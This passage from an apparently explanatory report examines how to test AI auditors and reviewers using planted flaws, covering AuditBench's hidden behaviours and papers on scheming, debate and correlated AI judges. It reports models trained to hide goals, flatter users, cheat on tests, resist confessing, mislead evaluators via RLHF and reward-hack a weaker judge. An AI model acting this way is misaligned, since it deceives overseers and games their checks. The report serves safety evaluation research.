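To see why, take E = 0 and suppose that the report contains one natural error, as easy to find as the planted ones. The checker will find every planted error but miss this one only if it would be the last of the S + 1 to turn up, which has a probability of 1/(S + 1). With 19 planted errors, that probability is 5%, so a checker who finds all 19 and nothing else can be 95% confident that the report has no natural errors, provided natural errors are no harder to find than planted ones.

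The 1977 report also describes a variant without planted errors, in which two people check the same work separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 25, and 6 are on both lists. The second person found 6 of the first person's 20, or 30%, so the second person's 25 are probably about 30% of all the errors, which puts the total at about 83. If some errors are hard for everybody to find, both people find mostly the easy ones, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Two AI checkers built on the same model would probably have this problem, because they tend to miss the same errors.

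Hidden behaviours in a target model need a different calculation, because a report of "nothing found" contains no natural finds to scale up. The analyst's recall goes into the earlier formula for the risk that remains after a pass. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the analyst finds 14 of 20 planted ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. A report of "nothing found" then lowers the risk from 10% to 3.4%, or only to 7.1% if real hidden behaviours are half as easy to find as planted ones. The starting figure of one in ten is a guess, since nobody knows how common such behaviours are.

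### Signs that give a planted flaw away

Planting a flaw can leave traces that a natural flaw would not. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each trained to have an unusual property. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and calculated the difference between the two models' average activations on the first five tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, translating this difference into words gave "Culinary". An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

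Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces appear because all the training examples share one subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed them, but sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour. An analyst that does well by reading such traces may do much worse on a flaw that arose during broad training.

A tester can find some giveaways without access to the model's internals. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers planted false facts in models by training them on invented documents. Asking a model whether it had any "surprising beliefs" often revealed the planted fact because of how the documents were written, so the researchers advise against describing the facts as surprising in them.

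Planting can also make a flaw *harder* to find by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace describe one that other researchers had trained to answer only "yes" or "no" about buying a car. Asked for its reasons, it gave none, which made the audit less successful. Among 19 models with planted quirks, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. To limit the damage, Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest blending the trained weights with the original ones:

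new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A lower q, between 0 and 1, keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the planted behaviour. They also test for traces by asking an AI judge to distinguish between the two models' written reasoning on ordinary mathematics problems. Accuracy near 50% means the judge cannot tell them apart.

A developer could test planted errors in a report the same way, by giving an AI the altered and original sentences without any evidence. If the AI picks out the altered sentences more often than chance, their wording reveals the alterations. This check serves the same purpose as an explanation-free rule in a simulation test.

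### Easy flaws and faulty clean items

A planted flaw may be too easy to find even if it has no telltale signs. On 42 of the chip designs, Mahmud could compare real bugs, written by AI code generators, with bugs that a program had planted by changing a single operation. The 12 reviewers missed 5.6% of the real bugs (28 of 504) but only 1.8% of the planted ones (9 of 504). A developer who relied on the planted bugs would have expected reviewers to miss about a third as many real bugs as they did. Mahmud suggests that the planted bugs were easier to find because a swapped operator is visible on its own, while a real bug sits in code that was generated to look right.

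One remedy is to use real errors that someone has since corrected. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* gives AI agents the original versions of coding benchmarks and tests whether they find the faults that the benchmarks' creators acknowledged in later updates. A developer could build a similar collection from old safety analyses, though the errors that people noticed may also be easier to find.

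The clean items are a problem when they contain real defects. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents. Those tasks had received an average of three hours of human review each, according to the post *every benchmark is broken*. In Dong's study, most of the supposedly sound packages that the AI reader flagged also had real defects.

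Suppose 20 of 200 items labeled clean are actually flawed, and a checker correctly flags 14 of them but wrongly flags 9 of the other 180. Its false-positive rate is 5%, but scoring against the answer key would give 23 out of 200, or 11.5%. An expert should therefore look at every flag on an item labeled clean before it counts as a false alarm.

The answer key can be wrong. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), AI auditors looked for broken rules in records of AI trading. In the first answer key, one of two labels counted as the defect and the other as a harmless reading of the same step. An auditor that chose the second label seemed biased, until the researchers realised that label described another real defect. They rebuilt the test with zero, one or two defects in each record and included a record only if its full list of violations matched the key exactly.

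### Finds that should not count

An analyst can also score well by guessing a lot. If there are 20 possible hidden behaviours and the analyst lists five for every model, the list will include the right one a quarter of the time by chance. The trading study's basic measure, target recall, gives full credit if the specified defect appears anywhere in the answer, so the study also reports false positives and how often the answer matches the key exactly. Another control is to score the analyst's report on one model against the behaviour planted in a different model. If that score is also high, the reports are too vague or list too much.

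Many tests score only the checker's verdict, which can be right for the wrong reason. If a checker rejects a report because of an imagined error and misses the planted one, the test still records a find. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* counted a find only if the agent identified the actual defect. By that rule, GPT-5.4 with the coding tool Codex found 35% to 60% of the defects. Recall based on verdicts alone overstated true detection by up to 54 percentage points.

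With an error of that size, a checker whose true recall is 40% would appear to have a recall of 94%. If 20% of claims are wrong and the false-positive rate is 10%, then 14% of the claims that pass are wrong, but the apparent recall would put that figure under 2%. A flag with the wrong reason can still help, because an expert who follows it up may find the real error. But an expert who looks only at the stated reason will find nothing wrong there and approve the claim.

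The gap can be much smaller. In Mahmud's study, 94% of the correct "buggy" verdicts named the real bug. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. Grading the reasons takes more work than counting verdicts. Mahmud had two AI judges compare each explanation with both versions of the design and the failed simulation. A third judge settled their disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the judges labelled false.

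### The cost for the sample report

Suppose one search for hidden behaviour costs $100 in computing. The developer plants 20 behaviours in copies of a model, trains 20 clean twins, and separately plants 20 errors in a copy of the sample report.

| Step | Computing | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the behaviours and train 40 models | $1,000 | 10 |
| Confirm that the behaviours appear only where they should | $200 | 4 |
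| Run the analyst's search on all 40 models | $4,000 | – |
| Grade the 40 results at 15 minutes each | – | 10 |
| Write and confirm 20 errors in the report | – | 10 |
| Run the checker and grade its flags | $200 | 6 |
| Total | $5,400 | 40 |

At $150 an hour, testing the analyst costs $8,800 and testing the checker costs $2,600. The total of $11,400 is nearly six times what the analyst spent on the report, and about a fifth of the cost of redoing it. But the results apply to the analyst and the checker, so the developer can use them for other reports. Spread over ten reports, the tests cost $1,140 per report. The developer has to run them again after any change to the model, instructions or tools of either the analyst or the checker.

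## What planted-flaw tests have found

A developer who has not yet run a planted-flaw test can get a rough idea of an analyst's recall from the published results of other tests. Some of these give an AI analyst a model with a planted behaviour, and others give an AI reviewer a paper or program with a planted error.

### The first auditing games

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four human teams to find it. The three teams that could search the model's training data succeeded, and the fourth did not. *AuditBench* describes another 2025 test in which talking to the models was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

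People can play such a game only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced the teams with AI agents. One agent won the hidden-goal game in 42% of attempts, and another found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. These tests used too few models to show which tools help an agent or whether its success would carry over to other behaviours.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

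*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Its researchers planted 14 behaviours in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, making four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely admit to their behaviour when asked.

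The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could set the target's instructions and hold long conversations with it. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if an AI judge found the right answer among the ten. The researchers did 16 runs on each target model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 runs in all.

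Three of the tools change what the target writes. In *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer and the target continues it. In *user sampling*, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In *text completion*, the target continues plain text outside any conversation. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which a second AI writes many varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and gives the agent the results.

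| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Running the same tool again would mostly find the same easy behaviours, as with repeated readings by the same AI reader. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs on one of the models that oppose AI regulation.

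Switching tools can help more than repeating a run. One planted behaviour is agreeing with users who are wrong, which is also the behaviour in the sample report's claim about attention heads. The agent found it in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat and in 41 of 64 with Petri's summaries. For the animal welfare behaviour, the agent succeeded in 60 runs with chat and 37 with the summaries. If runs succeed independently, one run with each tool would find the first behaviour about 74% of the time and the second about 97%.

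### Why good evidence often fails to help the agent

The researchers also checked whether the tools' output alone contained enough information to identify the behaviour. It often did, but the agent still failed.

One reason is that the agent neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. The unassisted agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that the assisted version revealed reliably. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

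Other tools misled the agent. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The attempt to make targets more honest also misled the agent, because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

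An agent can have the right evidence and still fail to think of the right explanation. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that produces the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

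This fits the earlier distinction between finding a flaw and confirming one. The researchers consider it easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but hard to pick the right hypothesis from very many. A tool that performs well alone may add little to an analyst's recall, so a developer needs to test the analyst and its tools together.

### How the training method changes the result

The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on 40,000 invented documents that describe it and others on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it. They also varied how strongly the models resisted confessing.

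The agent's average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest quarter of the models, which had learned from documents and resisted less, and 22.2% on the hardest quarter, which had learned from demonstrations and resisted more. On the hardest quarter, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The gap is even larger for the best tool, assisted text completion, which succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, so it must have averaged about 31% on the demonstration-trained half. This may be because a model trained on documents produces similar text when it continues plain text.

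Nobody knows which of these groups best resembles a model that picked up a bad behaviour by accident. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones, because narrow training leaves the kind of traces that Minder and colleagues detected. But the agent may have failed in some cases because the behaviour was only weakly planted. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more often than the original model did, but nearly half of those that Kane and colleagues checked failed a stricter test.

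Stronger investigators than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more. An AI analyst already does very well when the target is simple. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the analyst examined statistical models that predict outcomes such as death from a patient's details. It could only query the models, yet it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It listed the flaw first in 68 of those 69, so its success did not depend on making many guesses.

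The three misses were all on the same model, whose flaw was the smallest reversed effect in the test. The three runs on each of the 24 flawed models always agreed, so they count as 24 independent results, and the 95% interval for recall is 80% to 99%. An ordinary script found all 24 flaws, but its designers knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. If a developer can specify the possible flaws that precisely, an AI analyst may be unnecessary.

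### Errors planted in written work

AI reviewers of written work have a narrower task, because the error is somewhere in a document they can read in full. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*. The AI models caught nearly all the errors in a first set, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting important passages.

The best system, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors. It cost 30 cents per paper, or about four cents per error. Refine.ink, a commercial service, caught 57 at about $8.77 per error, including some that the other systems missed. All the systems together caught 93. This gain came from combining different systems, since running the same model three times found nothing new.

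Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got similar results in eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Their best system, which also ran on GPT-5.5, reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. It caught 71.6% of the planted errors, compared with 59.8% when GPT-5.5 reviewed each paper all at once. The combined findings of six models using the passage-by-passage system covered 83.3%.

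That system caught 85.2% of the errors in experimental design and analysis but only 47.3% of small changes to equations and numbers. Part of the difference may come from faulty test items. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous, and 2 not errors. The doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and altered empirical claims. The models also ran without extended reasoning, which probably matters more for checking an equation than for spotting a badly designed experiment.

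Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* that mathematical errors were among the easier ones to catch. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 75.6% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics and 91.1% in machine learning. Misreported citations were much harder to catch. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 caught 18.2% of them, while a system that had to fetch and read the cited papers caught 46.7%. Fetching the cited papers made no clear difference in machine learning, perhaps because the models already knew that literature.

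The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Two small models trained specifically on reviewing caught under 3%. A developer's statement that an AI reviewed a report therefore means little unless it also names the model and its instructions.

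An older test gives much lower figures. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted 713 errors in machine-learning papers, one per paper, each of which invalidated a key claim. The reviewer had to list the passages most likely to contain the error. The best model, GPT 5, included the right passage in its first three guesses 19.2% of the time and in its first ten 39.1% of the time. The more recent reviewers ran on better models, but they could also make far more guesses. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 51 comments per paper.

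### Missing information is the hardest to notice

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. Litvak had removed from one paper the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, experimental conditions and excluded data. Without these, a reader can't rule out selective reporting, but none of the systems flagged that risk.

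A wrong number usually conflicts with something else in the document. After a deletion, every remaining sentence can be true and consistent with the others, so the reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain to notice the gap. Litvak cites a separate test, AbsenceBench, in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when they had both the original and the shortened text.

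A safety analysis can mislead in the same way, for example by omitting that its search stopped early. Access to the logs and code helps, but even with them, Luo and colleagues' AI reader missed a third of the cases of selective reporting.

### How often reviewers flag sound work

Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the cost of four cents per error excludes the time needed to deal with false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Nobody checked whether the other roughly 440 comments were right. If an expert needed 30 minutes to settle each comment, the 51 comments on an average paper would take about 26 hours and cost $3,840.

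A reviewer that makes fewer comments costs less to follow up but catches fewer errors. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors with 227 comments. GPT-5.5 caught 19 more errors but made 285 more comments, or 15 for each additional error. At $75 of expert time per comment, each additional error caught costs $1,125.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure precision (the share of comments that are right) either, but they ran a public website where users could vote on comments. Users approved of 407 comments and disapproved of 283. An AI judge classified 109 of the disapproved comments as false alarms and 49 as trivial. Only 2.5% of comments received a vote, so these figures are weak evidence about the rest.

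*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) compared eight models as reviewers of scientific code. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 programs with no planted defect. The model that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound programs (58%). The researchers chose that model and accepted the extra rounds of revision its rejections caused.

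Some AI reviewers criticise even valid work. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) asked six models to look for problems in short statistical claims, and all six criticised every valid claim. In *SciReview*, where experts planted the errors, GPT-5.4 found 62% of them on average, but its score fell to 10% when any false alarm in a review reduced that review's credit to zero.

Zubeldia and colleagues report better results, with false-positive rates below 10% for most systems on unaltered copies of the papers. However, these rates cover only clear complaints, which AI judges or a program then tested. An expert who follows up a review also has to read the vague or tentative ones.

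Some apparent false alarms are correct. In the astrophysics study, whenever the GPT models rejected a sound program, they objected to the tests that came with it, and most of these objections were about real weaknesses in the tests or the code. Dong looked more closely at 20 flagged programs that had passed their hidden tests. Two of them gave a different answer from the reference program on an input the AI reader had mentioned. Nine gave the same answer as the reference program, and for the other nine the AI reader had mentioned no input that Dong could test.

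These mistakes in the answer key matter most when flaws are rare. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six reviewers accepted only about 1% of faulty programs but rejected 10.6% to 16.0% of correct ones. At the 16.0% rate, if one program in ten were faulty, 59% of the rejections would be of correct programs. Settling disputed labels lowered that share to 35%.

Reading only the findings marked as serious wouldn't save an expert much time, and it would miss real errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had one model review another's work and found that reviewers rated 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms. Some false alarms came from outdated knowledge, as when a reviewer said that an existing tool or feature did not exist. Reviewers seem especially likely to make that mistake with reports on newly released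 models.

### Real errors in published papers

Planted errors may be easier to find than the mistakes authors make themselves. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a collection of 91 errors in 83 published papers, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list. The other models scored close to zero. Over eight runs, models rarely found the same error more than once.

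AI reviewers have clearly improved since then. GPT-5.5's results on planted errors are more than three times as high as o3's on SPOT, and Litvak's repeated runs gave much steadier results. But the newer tests use different errors as well as better models, so the comparison does not show how GPT-5.5 would do on SPOT.

A test from late 2026 suggests that errors nobody planted are still hard to detect. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of AI-written code, half of which were wrong. Every wrong piece had a correct counterpart by the same agent for the same request. Seven lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

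No reviewer's recall exceeded its false-positive rate by more than 15 percentage points. A reviewer that rejects half of all correct code would therefore catch at most 65% of the wrong code. Even then, if 20% of the code is wrong to begin with, about 15% of the code the reviewer accepts would still be wrong. The reviewers might have done better with more information about the surrounding project than the researchers gave them.

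### What "nothing found" is worth in the sample report

The sample report's analyst searched for hidden behaviour and found none. If one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the analyst raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models, as in the earlier example, the recall figures from AuditBench give these results:

| Recall taken from AuditBench | Recall | Remaining risk after "nothing found" |
|---|---|---|
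| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.7% |
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of all tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 8.3% |

Finding no flaw through ordinary chat barely changes the estimated risk, while finding none with the best tool roughly halves it on average. However, the developer cannot know whether its own model resembles the easy test models or the hard ones.

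Even these figures may be too optimistic. The agent in AuditBench had to submit ten guesses, whether or not it had found anything, with no penalty for wrong ones. An analyst that can answer "nothing found" will sometimes do so when its seventh guess would have been right. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the test also provides no false-positive rate to replace the assumed 5%.

The developer can avoid losing those guesses by asking the analyst for its ten best hypotheses and testing each one. AuditBench confirmed its planted behaviours with 50 scenarios per model, scored by an AI judge. Testing ten hypotheses with 50 scenarios each would take 500 scenarios, or $25 at an assumed five cents per scenario. The developer should also run the same scenarios on an earlier model for comparison, which doubles the cost, because ordinary models sometimes flatter people too. "Nothing found" then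 means that the tests confirmed none of the ten hypotheses, and a checker can repeat any of those tests. It does not rule out a behaviour that was not among the ten.

An AI reviewer that reads the finished report adds little, because the most likely flaw in a report of "nothing found" is an omission. The developer can make omissions easier to detect by deciding beforehand what the report must contain, such as the number of prompts, the tools, every hypothesis the analyst tested and every run that crashed. A program can then compare the report with the platform's log and flag whatever the analyst left out.

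## What is left to human judgement

A program can compare a report with a list of required contents, but somebody has to decide what belongs on the list. In the planted-error test, Litvak took one of the psychology papers and deleted the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. A program would have missed the gap if its list had not included that explanation.

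The procedures also leave open whether a test measures what matters. For example, the sample report's 5,000 transcripts might all come from routine office work, while the developer mostly worries about how the model behaves when it can edit its own training code.

Somebody also has to decide what the results mean together. Suppose the feature explanations and the claim about the six attention heads pass their checks, the spot check finds few errors, and the analyst finds 58% of planted behaviours. None of the procedures turns those results into a probability that the model is safe to release.

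### Why people may judge these questions badly

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-produced research could lead people to approve a dangerous model even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive them. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, each generation of AI agents studies the safety of the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which the paper defines as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

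Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear criterion for success and that people systematically misjudge. Both conditions matter, because people can reliably recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. They are much less reliable at judging what a research result implies. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually corrected them. A developer that wrongly judges a powerful model to be safe may not be corrected in time.

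The next premise is that developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides some direct evidence. In its experiments, such training raised people's approval of a model's programs by 14.3 percentage points but barely made the programs more correct, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. When the researchers trained with a more accurate reward, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so flaws in the reward probably caused much of the problem.

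AI errors may also be unfamiliar to reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. More advanced systems might rely on arguments that no person can follow.

Finally, the outputs share causes. The agents have the same weights and training data, the studies use the same methods, and the human reviewers have biases in common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.391. The correction for grouped transcripts also works here:

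effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much evidence as about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.391). Using models from different families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family or the prompt does not eliminate shared errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so they may make fewer mistakes but agree more often on the ones that remain.

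These premises make undetected errors more likely but don't show how common they are. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

### Ten favourable studies with one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They give no numbers, so the numbers here are invented.

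Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe. A safe model always gets a favourable result, and an unsafe one gets a favourable result in half of all studies. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model gets ten favourable results with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that a model with ten favourable results is unsafe is then

(0.1 × 1/1,024) / (0.1 × 1/1,024 + 0.9) ≈ 0.01%

Now suppose that all ten studies assume that unsafe models show a particular pattern of internal activity, and that there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, the studies cannot detect an unsafe model, which gets a favourable result every time. The probability that an unsafe model gets ten favourable results becomes

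0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

The chance that the model is unsafe is now (0.1 × 0.101) / (0.1 × 0.101 + 0.9), or about 1.1%. That is a hundred times higher, although every study reported its result correctly.

| Favourable studies | Risk if independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1.1% |

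Ninety more studies of the same kind would reduce the risk very little, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. A single favourable study that did not need the assumption would halve the risk to about 0.6%. The result also depends on the 10% chance that the assumption is false. If that chance were 30%, ten studies would leave a risk of 3.2%. We can't tell from the ten studies whether 10% or 30% is right, because a safe model would produce the same results either way.

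Real dependencies are harder to trace. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, and that a new ability in the next model could invalidate many studies at once. They suggest borrowing *Bayesian belief networks* from safety engineering. These diagrams show how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

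Reviewers who distrust AI-produced research might give it less weight, but they would have to know roughly how much less. In the example, treating the ten studies as three independent ones gives a risk of 1.4%, close to the correct 1.1%. Giving the research too little weight would waste most of its value.

### Claims that are unsafe to test

In most fields, people eventually find out whether a judgement was right by acting on it. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note to colleagues at AISI, Griffin argues that some safety claims are "unsafe to verify" this way. Giving a new drug to patients directly tests whether it works but may kill them, and the results of a safe test in a petri dish may not carry over to patients.

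People who try to make AI more capable can test an idea fairly directly and safely by seeing whether it raises benchmark scores or profits. But nobody can test safety by releasing a misaligned superintelligence, observing the catastrophe and then fixing the model.

A developer can safely test the sample report's claim that the model goes along with users who are wrong, but not whether the model would switch off its own monitoring in a situation where the attempt would succeed. The developer can simulate that situation, and somebody then has to judge whether the model would behave the same way in reality.

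This problem affects only part of the overall assessment. Engineers who test self-driving cars and similar machines list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests have covered. A developer could do the same for many of a model's uses. The list can never be complete, but it replaces part of a vague judgement with something others can inspect and extend.

### Splitting a judgement into easier ones

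If a question is too hard to judge, people could divide it into smaller questions and combine the answers. "Is this model safe to release?" might become "Are the transcript labels accurate?" and "Do the transcripts resemble real use?" The spot check helps with the first question, while the second still requires judgement but is easier than the original. Bowkis and colleagues consider splitting useful as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but whether this holds for safety research is an open question.

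Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a way of dividing work between people and a model on 191 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model split each question into parts and proposed answers, people answered the parts where its confidence was low, and the model combined the results into a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on very difficult exam questions, but it did not rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The researchers think this was because the parts dealt with what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. There were few questions of each type, so the sizes of the gains are rough.

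Another way to split a question is to have AI advisers who disagree work together to reduce their dispute to simpler points that a judge can check. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this raised the accuracy of weaker judges by 12.9% on average. The method should work better for a dispute about whether the six attention heads cause a behaviour than for one about how much that finding matters.

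Splitting does not solve the problem of shared assumptions, because somebody has to combine the answers. In the example of the ten studies, ten reviewers could each judge one study correctly, and a developer who multiplied their results would still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Debate and AI critics

In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge might need to read. One AI writes out every step of a long computation. Its opponent points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with s steps, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. With a million steps, that is about 20 bits to find the disputed step and 3 to check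 it.

The proof requires every step to have a right answer that the judge can recognise. A question such as "How relevant is this experiment to the next model?" may have no such answer. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, while a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

In experiments, debate between AI models somewhat improves people's judgement. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main experiment, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser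 argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing gives. The starting figure was low partly by design, because about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Weighted voting among several judges worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance.

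Debate can also be part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to write mathematical solutions that a weaker AI judge would accept. When trained only to write solutions, the model learned to fool the judge. When they also trained it to criticise solutions and showed the judge those criticisms, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the added training.

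In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real flaw. Kenton and colleagues could measure how well the judge did because the mathematics problems had known answers. A developer using debate to judge whether a model is safe would have no known answers to compare with.

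AI critics are more clearly useful when they can point to a specific mistake, since confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system in which one part proposes errors in a solution and another rejects the trivial and imaginary ones. With the same low limit on wrongly rejected valid solutions, this system required 46% fewer human reviews of invalid solutions, on average, than having AIs vote. That would save time checking the sample report's code and calculations. But a critic that shares the report's mistaken assumption will probably not object to it.

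### Practice on checkable tasks

Instead of improving human judgement, a developer could train an AI to judge well on tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then asking it to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. The two tasks look related, and a model that predicts the tests well may have learned a lot about what drives model behaviour.

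If the existing tests do not measure honesty, though, the model learns to predict a flawed measure. Checking whether the skill has carried over to the new experiment also requires someone to judge that experiment, which people could not do reliably in the first place.

Researchers can study the problem on questions that experts can answer but other people cannot. Only non-experts train or assist the AI, and the experts then grade the result. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. Success on either kind of question would be encouraging, but a developer would still have to predict whether it extends to questions that no expert can answer.

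### Condensing many studies into a few

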